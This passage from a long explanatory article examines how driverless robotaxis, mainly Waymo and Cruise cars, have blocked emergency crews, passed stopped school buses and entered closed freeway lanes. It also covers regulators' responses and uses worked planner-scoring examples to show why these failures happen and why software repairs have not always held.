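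Drivers also do a lot that isn't in the code. If parked cars fill the right-hand kerb, a driver might pull left or carry on to the next gap. At a red light, the driver at the front of the queue may edge over the stop line to let an ambulance through, even though the code requires drivers to stop clear of the intersection. People work out what a firefighter's wave means partly from where the firefighter is looking, because the same wave can mean "go" for one driver and "turn round" for another.

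Robotaxis in 2026 reacted to sirens at least some of the time, unlike the car that Landolfi and Dragan simulated. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department describes fire engines getting stuck nose to nose with a Waymo car that had stopped in response to the siren.

### How can a car fail to clear the way?

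The car first has to detect the siren and locate it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*, did both with two cheap microphones. Their system detected 99.16 percent of sirens from emergency vehicles 10 to 50 metres away. At that range, half of its direction estimates were off by no more than 9.6 degrees, and half of its distance estimates were off by no more than 9.3 metres.

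That is accurate enough to show that an ambulance is near, but not which lane it is in. At 50 metres, an error of 9.6 degrees shifts the ambulance's estimated position more than eight metres to one side, or over two lanes. Distance errors can also make an approaching ambulance seem to be driving away. Suppose it goes from 50 metres away to 35 in one second. If the first estimate is nine metres too short and the second nine metres too long, the ambulance appears to have gone from 41 metres away to 44. Averaging more estimates would correct this, but that takes time.

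Two microphones can also confuse front and back. The software can estimate direction from the delay between the sound's arrival at one microphone and at the other:

$$\Delta t=\frac{d\sin\theta}{c}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the microphones, $\theta$ is the siren's angle from straight ahead, and $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 m/s. If the microphones are one metre apart on the left and right of the car, a siren 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead reaches the left one about 1.5 milliseconds earlier. A siren 30 degrees to the left of directly behind produces the same delay. With more microphones, the car can tell the two apart, though echoes from buildings make this harder. Sun and colleagues' average direction error was 19.2 degrees, twice the median, so some of their estimates were badly wrong. Confusing front and back might be one reason.

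Cameras can identify an ambulance once its flashing lights come into view. But a bus or a street corner can hide the lights until the ambulance is very close, and the Ben-Gurion tests showed that the flashing can make an image detector stop detecting a vehicle at night.

Next, the car has to estimate where the emergency vehicle is going. On 17 August 2023 a driverless Cruise car entered a San Francisco intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine. One passenger went to hospital. Cruise said its car had identified the engine almost as soon as it came into view from behind the buildings on the corner. The engine was in the oncoming lane to get round a red light, which Cruise said had made its path harder to predict. The car braked too late. Human drivers who hear a siren often slow down before crossing, even on green and without knowing where the siren is. An autonomous car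 could do the same, though it would sometimes slow down needlessly.

The car then needs somewhere to move out of the way. The San Francisco Fire Department recorded a failure at this step in April 2022, when a Cruise car stopped beside a rubbish truck and blocked the only gap Engine 12 could get through.

Obeying the rule can also block a fire engine. Suppose a one-way street has five metres of clear road between two rows of parked cars. A robotaxi two metres wide pulls over to within 30 centimetres of one row and stops, which leaves 2.7 metres. A fire engine needs about three metres, including its mirrors, so it can't pass. If there is a gap in the parked cars 60 metres ahead, the robotaxi could reach it in about nine seconds at 25 km/h. A planner will choose to drive to the gap only if its score includes the delay to the engine. If it subtracts points for driving on after a siren but none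 for delaying the engine, stopping scores highest.

Finally, the car has to move in time. If a robotaxi waiting at a light detects the siren of an ambulance 50 metres away, and the ambulance is doing 50 km/h, it arrives in 3.6 seconds. If the robotaxi is driving towards the ambulance at 30 km/h, they meet in 2.3 seconds. If it is driving ahead of the ambulance at 30 km/h, the ambulance takes nine seconds to catch up. A siren often carries much further, and a car can use the extra time if it starts looking for a gap before it knows the ambulance's route.

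A Waymo car in San Francisco failed at several of these steps on 21 March 2023. A fire crew was driving along Palou Street with lights and siren on when the oncoming car turned in front of them and stopped for about a minute, according to Mission Local (2023). The turn suggests the software either missed the fire engine or misjudged where it was going, and the car then failed to find a way out.

### What happened in Austin?

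On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car sitting across the road blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. A bystander's video shows the car inching forward without clearing the way. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's external speaker, then got in and drove it away (CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). By then the ambulance had reversed out and taken another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

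Waymo says the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way. The video is compatible with this, because a car halfway through a U-turn blocks more of the street than it did before turning. If Waymo is right, the software had detected the ambulance but chose a bad way to yield. Pulling over to one side might have been enough, but nobody has published the car's log or the width of the free space beside it.

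Robert Luckritz, who runs the local ambulance service, said that his crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. He was speaking about the response as a whole. The blocked ambulance evidently lost some time, but other crews had probably already arrived.

### Why do the cars drive into fires and police scenes?

Once fire engines have parked at a fire, their sirens may be off, and a car that reacts only to moving emergency vehicles has nothing to yield to. The car needs to recognise that the street is closed by detecting the parked engines, hoses, flares, tape and people on foot. It then has to stay out or, if it is already inside, leave by a safe route.

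Late on 12 June 2022, Engine 14 in San Francisco was supplying water to a fire through large hoses laid across the street. An autonomous car stopped at the hoses and then drove over them, according to the San Francisco Fire Department. The stop suggests that the software detected something in the road and then classified it as safe to cross. That would be right for a cable or a strip of rubber, but driving over a pressurised hose can burst it or cut off the water to a crew inside a building.

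Mission Local published many similar cases from 2023. On 22 January a Cruise car kept driving towards firefighters and their hoses on Hayes Street while one yelled and banged on the bonnet, until a firefighter smashed its window. Two days later another Cruise car stopped on top of a hose, between the crew and their engine, and stayed for several minutes before anyone reached an operator through the intercom. On 5 August a Waymo car parked between a fire engine and a burning car, so firefighters had to carry a pressurised hose around it.

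In February a police officer shouted at a Waymo car that was creeping towards a hose. Officers also discussed lighting a flare to keep it back, and eventually put the car in park and waited for Waymo to collect it (KALW (2023)). Any human driver would have understood the shouting, but the car may have treated the officer as a pedestrian to avoid and kept looking for a path around him.

A stationary car can do as much harm as a moving one. On 14 July 2023, a Cruise car stopped outside a burning, fully occupied apartment building, blocking both positions from which a fire truck could raise its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, but the car didn't move.

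*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) sets out the steps emergency crews take to deal with a stuck car. They first try hand signals. If those fail, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone and speaker, and the company may try to move the car remotely. If that fails too, the company can release the controls so that someone on the scene can drive the car away. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports, from body-camera video, that a deputy constable had to do this with an empty Waymo car that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building.

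Each step in clearing a blocking car can take minutes. In June 2023 a Waymo car blocked Engine 2 inside its San Francisco station during an urgent call, and a Waymo employee needed more than two minutes to get the car moving. Two days later a driverless car blocked the same engine, and putting the car into manual mode took over eight minutes.

### Would a digital alert solve the problem?

An ambulance could broadcast its position and planned route by radio. A car that received the message wouldn't have to locate the siren, and might be warned before the ambulance came round the corner. It would also know where the ambulance was going, unless its driver changed route. But the car would still have to find a gap and move into it, and Elias's account of nose-to-nose encounters suggests that cars now often fail at this.

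During a fire or a police operation, officials can tell robotaxi companies which area to avoid, and the companies can then reroute their cars, a method known as geofencing. San Francisco already sends these "avoid the area" messages. They faced a severe test on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of the city, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Many Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark.

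At 5:32 that evening, dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and told the autonomous car companies to "avoid the area". They sent the companies another message at 5:37. At 5:43 a Waymo car was blocking Grant Avenue, and an additional fire crew couldn't get past. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders and was still on hold at 5:53.

SFMTA doesn't say whether the car entered the street before or after the messages. If it was already stuck, a message to stay away couldn't have helped. An alert only works if the company passes it to the cars quickly and the cars can still move. A power cut can disable many of them at once. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of more than two minutes that day among 829 cars in the affected area. The cars drove on after 96 percent of these stops, but someone may have had to fetch the car in the other 64 or so.

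Too few people were answering the hotline. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., spending a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls. One member of staff was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, while the city's emergency service was receiving 40 percent more calls than usual. In a similar failure earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers sent several "avoid the area" messages and spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

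### How often does it happen?

By 8 August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work that year, most of them since May. At its recent average of about 500 calls a day, the department would have answered around 110,000 calls in that time, or roughly 2,000 for each report. Firefighters don't write a report every time, so the true number of cases was probably higher.

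City officials had also counted almost 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars since the service began, though most probably didn't involve an emergency crew. The officials thought the 600 were likely a fraction of the total, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose their counts (City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023)).

In July 2026 Elias said there were 31 internal fire department reports. ABC7 San Francisco doesn't give the period they cover, so the figure may not be comparable with 2023's. If the periods are similar, the cars have improved a great deal, because Waymo's fleet in the city is now several times the size of Cruise's in 2023. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, also said he had seen improvements over the previous couple of years. But a fall in reports can also mean that crews have stopped bothering to write them.

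Human drivers also block fire engines because they panic, play loud music or park badly, but firefighters can usually shout at the driver and get the car moved within seconds. A fair comparison would count the minutes lost as well as the number of incidents. The companies have the logs to do this for their own cars.

### Has anyone come to harm?

The worst documented delay, also on 20 December 2025, lasted 40 minutes. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff first rang the company at 5:28, and at 5:55 they asked again when a field team would arrive. SFMTA doesn't describe the patient's condition, so we can't tell whether the delay did any harm.

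City records show three incidents that day in which Waymo cars affected the fire department, which received 801 calls in 24 hours. In the third, the first crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get in. The city found 42 reported incidents involving autonomous cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and emergency services came up in about a fifth of those 42 reports. The agency warns that its records weren't designed to measure this and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

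Officials generally describe the harm so far as lost time and a risk of something worse. Cathy Chase, who heads the lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said in July 2026 that the failures had not yet caused a "major" catastrophe, but that nobody should rely on luck. This seems reasonable. A two-minute delay does almost no harm when the call is about a burning rubbish bin, but it can be fatal for someone whose heart has stopped. A fleet that causes short delays at random will sooner or later delay a crew responding to an emergency that serious.

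The delays also take up emergency workers' time. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that emergency workers were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo replied that first responders had asked for a way to move its cars and that it aimed to limit how often they used it. Its representative at the hearing also cited the 1,000 local first responders it had helped to train, which lends some support to Carroll's complaint.

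### Why did a Waymo car try to pass a police traffic break?

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while others cleared debris from the road. In a traffic break like this, patrol cars slow the traffic by driving ahead of it with their lights flashing, often weaving across all the lanes. There is no barrier and usually no sign. Drivers stay behind because they recognise what the police are doing, or because everyone else does.

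A driverless Waymo car tried to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break. Video from another vehicle shows it edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating, before an officer swerves into the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). The Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their cars to block it and that it then stayed back with the other traffic (Police1, *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*).

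A planner that doesn't account for this custom would favour passing. Suppose the patrol cars are doing 20 mph. Over five seconds, a car that stays behind them covers 45 metres, and a car that gets past and drives at 65 mph covers 145. At one point per metre, as in the score for the delivery van, passing scores 100 points more. The police have cleared the road ahead, so the planner predicts no collision. The planner needs a large penalty for passing police cars that are holding traffic, and the perception software has to recognise when they are doing so.

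Waymo hasn't explained which of these was missing, and had not replied to questions when the story first appeared. The car's hesitation fits either explanation, but the car could also have been waiting for a bigger gap.

A digital alert would not have helped, because the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo about the incident. Officers set up a traffic break within minutes of finding debris, and they are too busy driving to send messages to several companies. The car had to identify the traffic break from its own sensor data, which showed patrol cars with flashing lights and a line of drivers who weren't trying to pass.

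The incident was one of two that led to California's freeway ban five days later. The other involved closed construction lanes, and the state based its finding of an imminent hazard mainly on those lanes, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

### What have regulators done?

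On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers. He listed cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency", engineers' term for a design that isn't good enough even when every part works (NHTSA (2026)).

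Morrison also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and he was right about fleets. A single driver may go weeks without having to make way for a fire engine, but Waymo's San Francisco fleet as a whole must meet them constantly, so the companies have plenty of examples to learn from.

The letter has less force than its language suggests. It names no company, gives no number of incidents and, as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* points out, specifies no penalties. Morrison asked the companies to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July, and said the agency would use its enforcement powers against those that didn't deal with significant safety concerns. NHTSA has also begun work on national performance standards for autonomous cars and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017,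 according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

Later that month Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, announced a bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, at a San Francisco fire station (Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). It would require companies to give emergency services a response plan and run a 24-hour hotline. It would also give officials a way to geofence an emergency and require NHTSA to write national emergency standards. Waymo's head of federal policy, Tiffany Moore, said the company supported a federal framework and efforts to standardise how developers work with first responders. The bill included no money for training emergency workers, which Mullin acknowledged was an obstacle, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

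Waymo already had a hotline on 20 December, so requiring one would not have helped that day unless the rule also set a maximum waiting time. The geofencing provision would help most with cars that are still moving and outside the geofenced area.

California already has some of these powers. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has let emergency officials send a company a geofencing message. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. On Grant Avenue, a car was still blocking the street 11 minutes after the first message, so meeting this deadline could have cleared the street sooner if the car could still drive.

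Rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026 also let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and let the department restrict where or how a fleet operates (Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026)). Before this, an officer who stopped a driverless car had nobody to ticket. San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan also wants to charge companies a fee to recover the city's costs whenever a car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. In July the city attorney was still drafting that law.

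Restrictions probably put more pressure on a large company than citations do. A traffic fine is trivial for a business of Waymo's size, and nobody reported a citation for the traffic break on Interstate 280. The freeway restriction took away a service that Waymo had been selling in five markets. Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, the department wants proof that its cars reliably detect and respond to emergency vehicles and construction zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

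## Why do autonomous cars pass stopped school buses and enter closed roads, even after repairs?

American law states fairly exactly what a driver must do at a stopped school bus or a closed lane, whereas a police traffic break relies on custom. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke both rules in 2025 and 2026, even after the company repaired the software. A car can follow a written rule only if it recognises the situation the rule covers and its planner gives the rule enough weight against the other factors it scores.

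### What must a driver do at a school bus?

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. In Texas, the rule applies to traffic from both directions. Drivers must wait until the bus starts moving again, its driver waves them on, or its red lights stop flashing.

Drivers don't have to stop for a stopped school bus on the other side of a road divided by a barrier or a strip of land. A painted turn lane in the middle doesn't count as a divider. Drivers on a freeway also don't have to stop if the bus is in a loading area where pedestrians may not cross. The car has to identify the bus, check its signals and work out whether the middle of the road has a physical divider or only paint.

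A school bus's red lights face forwards and backwards, and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is on the driver's side, so a car coming out of a side street on the bus's right may detect neither.

A Waymo car in Atlanta approached from that side on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, passing close to students getting off on the right, and drove down the whole left side past the extended stop arm. The angle might explain why the car started moving again, but not why it kept going once it was in front of the bus.

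NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other cars in the fleet had likely done the same.

### Why did the cars stop and then drive on?

Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, which is sensible when a robotaxi is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the road.

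The rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release and hadn't caused this behaviour until the new prediction software triggered it at the wrong moment. Engineers who tested the rule and the predictions separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed stopped school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an urgent update that gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over keeping out of another vehicle's way. The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That probably makes them less dangerous than a distracted driver doing the same thing, but a bus can hide a child crossing in front of it until the last moment, as the Suburban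 hid the girl in Santa Monica.

On 20 November, lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, sent Waymo a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), which counted 19 violations since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of them, a car passed a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

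Some cars didn't receive the update until 17 November, so those five violations don't prove that it failed. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during morning and afternoon school travel hours. Waymo declined and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

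### What happened after every car had the update?

The district reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The district also staged a four-hour test with seven buses and two Waymo cars, then recorded two or three more violations, according to School Transportation News.

The best-documented violation happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus was picking up students on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turn lane. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

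The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. A car that copied the traffic around it would have broken the law even without the assistant's wrong answer.

The November update probably couldn't have prevented this. It gave priority to staying stopped for a bus with active signals, but after the assistant's answer the car presumably no longer treated the signals as active. The NTSB hasn't explained the assistant's mistake. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, which could mislead someone who glanced at a video, though the stop arms were out the whole time. A safer design would keep the car waiting if its sensors still detected a stop arm, or would ask a second person. Either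 would add only a short delay.

Two days later, a Waymo car passed a bus on a route for students with special needs. On 25 March, another passed a bus that had stopped for students, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concluded that the recall had not completely fixed the problem.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

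The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the period afterwards could include 36 school weeks. If there were 20 incidents before and 25 after (invented numbers), the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.7. NHTSA has kept the real total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The later violations do show that the update didn't eliminate the behaviour.

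### Do human drivers pass school buses more often?

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, about 98,000 bus drivers in 36 states counted some 66,000 illegal passes in a single day, or roughly two for every three buses.

Waymo's 1.5 violations a week in Austin seem few by comparison, but a fair comparison also depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus. If the district runs 400 buses and people pass them at the national rate, that would be about 1,350 illegal passes a week, or 900 for every violation by a Waymo car. Waymo's cars would then be less than a quarter as likely as people to pass a stopped bus if they were one in 200 of the vehicles that met one, but more than twice as likely if they were one in 2,000.

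The counts also come from different methods. Bus drivers in the survey noted passes while watching children and traffic, whereas cameras on Austin's buses film vehicles passing the stop arm. Waymo's Safety Board looked at rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the company left those rates out of the filing, so outsiders can't check its claim that its cars do better than people.

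A fleet's violations also share a cause more often than human drivers' violations do. Fining one driver has little effect on the others, but a software change can improve every Waymo car within days, or make them all worse, as the August release did.

### How do cones close a lane that the map shows as open?

When a road crew closes a lane, a robotaxi has to follow temporary signs and cones where they conflict with its stored map. On an American freeway, signs first warn drivers of the work. An arrow board, which is a trailer with a large panel of lamps, then directs them out of the lane, and a slanting line of cones gradually closes it. More cones run alongside the closed lane to the end of the work area.

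People see a line of cones as a barrier, even when the gaps are wide enough to drive through. Beside a closed lane, the federal manual on traffic signs allows the gap between cones, in feet, to be up to twice the speed limit in mph. At 65 mph that is 130 feet, or about 40 metres, so a car at that speed passes a cone every 1.4 seconds. If its software treats each cone only as a small object to avoid, the car will have plenty of room to drive between them.

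The same equipment can also mean different things. A flashing arrow on an arrow board means drivers should change lanes, but if only the board's four corner lamps flash, it means they should be careful. Cones don't close a lane or road when they are stacked on a parked lorry or when a crew has forgotten to collect them. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that an automated car can identify everything on the road but "many times, it can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

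### How did Waymo's cars get into freeway construction zones?

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone, and on 19 April this happened five more times. The road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall filing that it restricted freeway driving until it had made changes that included better awareness of closures.

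On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Better information about planned closures evidently hadn't been enough. Elliot Slade was in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone that month. He recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the freeway, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

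Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and filed a recall of 3,871 cars on 17 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected a possible zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. Every driverless car had the software by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

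Waymo's cars began entering closed roads again in the autumn. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. By 9 November the company had already changed its operational design domain to keep cars away from closures.

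California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions” into zones where people were working, and a car's attempt to pass the police traffic break on 6 November. The department said the cars had entered the zones despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything.

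Eleven incidents in 40 days is only slightly better than the 13 that Waymo listed for the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because by then Waymo had more cars and had added freeway service in Austin in September, but it hasn't published its freeway mileage. If its list is complete, the cars drove on freeways without an incursion for about three months after the June repair. A software release or a new type of closure in October might then have brought the problem back, though Waymo hasn't said so.

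On 19 November Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times reported the next day that the company was still working on the remedy and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways until it had one.

### How can avoiding one hazard send a car into another?

Besides failing to recognise construction zones, Waymo's software could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which could send a car into a closed lane. The company didn't say what those hazards were.

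Suppose a robotaxi is doing 65 mph when a lorry on its right starts to drift towards it. The lane on its left is closed, and looks empty between the cones. The car can brake and stay in its lane, or it can move left. With the penalty of 1,000 points for a collision from the delivery van example, and invented probabilities, the planner compares these costs:

| | Brake and stay | Move between the cones |
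|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 6% | 0.5% |
| Average collision penalty | 60 | 5 |
| Penalty for entering a closed lane | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 35 |

The planner moves left because that has the lower total penalty. Its collision estimate for the closed lane is also too low. A planner that predicts five seconds ahead covers about 145 metres at this speed, so a crew working 300 metres up the road doesn't affect the estimate. The penalty for entering the lane has to account for the risk to workers the car can't yet detect, and 30 points is too low.

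If engineers raise the closed-lane penalty to 300, the total penalty for moving left is 305 and the car stays in its lane. But the planner applies the full 300 only if the software puts the probability that the lane is closed at 100 percent. If the software puts it at 10 percent, because it has detected two cones and no sign, the average closed-lane penalty is 30 again and the car moves left. It stays in its lane only when the probability is above about 18 percent. Waymo therefore had to repair both how its software recognizes closures and how heavily it penalizes entering them, since a fault in either can send a car into a closed lane.

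Engineers can also rank the rules instead of adding up points. The planner then compares its options on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. This works well at a school bus, where waiting is nearly always safe, but badly on the freeway. If avoiding collisions ranks first, any difference in collision risk decides the choice, and the rule against entering closed lanes almost never has an effect. If the closed-lane rule ranks first, the car won't enter a closed lane even to avoid a certain crash. A workable ranking needs a threshold, such as staying out of closed lanes unless the chance of a serious collision is above 20 percent, and the engineers then have to choose the threshold and estimate that chance accurately.

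### Why doesn't a repair carry over to the next case?

Engineers usually repair the cause they have found, but the same mistake can have several causes. A car can pass a school bus because its software classifies it as blocking the bus, because it fails to detect the signals, or because a remote assistant gives it the wrong answer. Waymo's November 2025 update mainly dealt with the first cause. The company said the update also included other improvements around school buses, but gave no details.

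Another difficulty is the number of possible scenes. Suppose a school bus can be one of five models, and a car can approach it from four directions, by day, at dusk or at night, on a wet or dry road, with or without a divider, and with the stop arm in view or hidden. These factors give 480 combinations. In a four-hour test, two cars that each make one pass every two minutes can make 240 passes. They can try at most half the combinations even once, let alone often enough to find a mistake that the car makes one time in fifty.

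Neural networks make it harder to judge whether a repair has worked. When engineers retrain a network on pictures of the closures it missed, it may learn what those closures had in common, such as the crew's type of cone or the floodlights behind it, instead of that a line of cones closes a lane. If so, it will do well on replays of the old incidents but fail at the next closure that looks different.

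Later software changes can also undo a repair. The older rule about priority vehicles became dangerous only when Waymo changed its prediction software, and a later release could break the November update in the same way. Engineers guard against this by rerunning old incidents on every new version, which catches the failures they already know about.

A list of planned closures could have stopped the Phoenix cars, if it was accurate and reached them in time. But such a list, like the weather limits that Waymo used against floods, can't cover a hazard that appears without notice, such as a lane that a crew closes after a crash.

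### What would show that a repair had worked?

The clearest evidence would be the number of violations per encounter before and after the repair. Suppose Waymo's cars had passed one in every 200 stopped buses before the update. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 2,000, the company would need about 6,000 encounters in a row without a violation. If the fleet met 300 stopped buses a day, that would take 20 school days. Waymo could calculate and publish the violation rate from its cars' sensor records, but it would need outside records to count buses that the cars never detected. The cameras on Austin's buses could supply some of those records.

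Waymo's claim of no citations since March is informative even without the number of encounters. Austin had roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November 2026. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would have committed about 30. Even if only two in five led to a citation, the company would have received about 12, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in 100,000. If the claim is true, and the district was still issuing citations as before, the cars have improved a great deal. The improvement probably came from changes made after the recall, because the violations continued until late March.

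For freeway closures, the useful figure is the share of closures where any car entered a closed lane. Seven cars did so on 18 May, but if they all met the same closure with the same software, that is closer to one failure than to seven. The closures counted should be ones the engineers didn't use to develop the repair, and should span several states, with different crews and equipment.

Kelety reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is a safe way to collect this evidence. The company would have to count it as a failure each time a specialist took over to keep the car out of a closed lane. It would also have to count the times the car braked or changed lanes for cones that weren't closing anything, since a car can avoid every construction zone by stopping at any cone.

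## What happens when an autonomous car follows the rules too strictly?

The last kind of failure Landolfi and Dragan list is following a rule too conservatively. A car may detect everything in the scene correctly and still wait while every human driver goes.

### When is obeying a rule a mistake?

At an American four-way stop, every driver must stop, and whoever arrived first goes first. In practice, many drivers never fully stop, and edge forward to show they mean to go. Suppose a robotaxi checks once a second and enters only when the cars on the other three approaches are all stationary. If each of those cars is rolling 60 percent of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, the robotaxi waits about 16 seconds on average. If each is rolling 90 percent of the time, the average wait is nearly 17 minutes. A car that doesn't edge forward also gives other drivers no sign that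 it is about to go, so they take its turn. The freezing robot gets stuck in a crowd for much the same reason, because its predictions don't account for people making room.

Waymo's cars used to let a human driver go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Bindley (2025), *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*.

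A solid centre line can trap a car for longer. In the delivery van example, the robotaxi stopped behind the van because its planner deducts 30 points for each second across the line. If it pulled out from a standstill, it would gain about 25 points for the 25 metres it covered in the next five seconds, but lose 90 for spending three of those seconds across the line, for a total of about −65. Staying put scores zero. These scores are the same every time the planner replans, so the robotaxi stays until the van leaves. One San Francisco passenger told Bindley that she had spent several minutes in a Waymo behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

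Engineers could subtract a point for every second the car has already waited, and after 65 seconds it would drive round the stopped vehicle. But doing this behind a school bus would be dangerous, so the software still has to determine why the vehicle ahead has stopped.

The speed limit is a harder case because the other drivers are breaking the law. If a robotaxi does 65 mph in a lane where the other cars do 75, and there are 20 of them per mile, about 200 cars an hour catch up with it and have to brake or change lanes. Matching their speed also adds risk, because a car at 75 mph carries a third more energy into a crash than one at 65 and needs a third more distance to brake. When Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, a spokeswoman said its cars would stay at or below 65 mph, "following the flow of traffic", but might sometimes do 68 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi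 company Waymo will take to freeways*). Even at 68, they would fall behind traffic doing 75.

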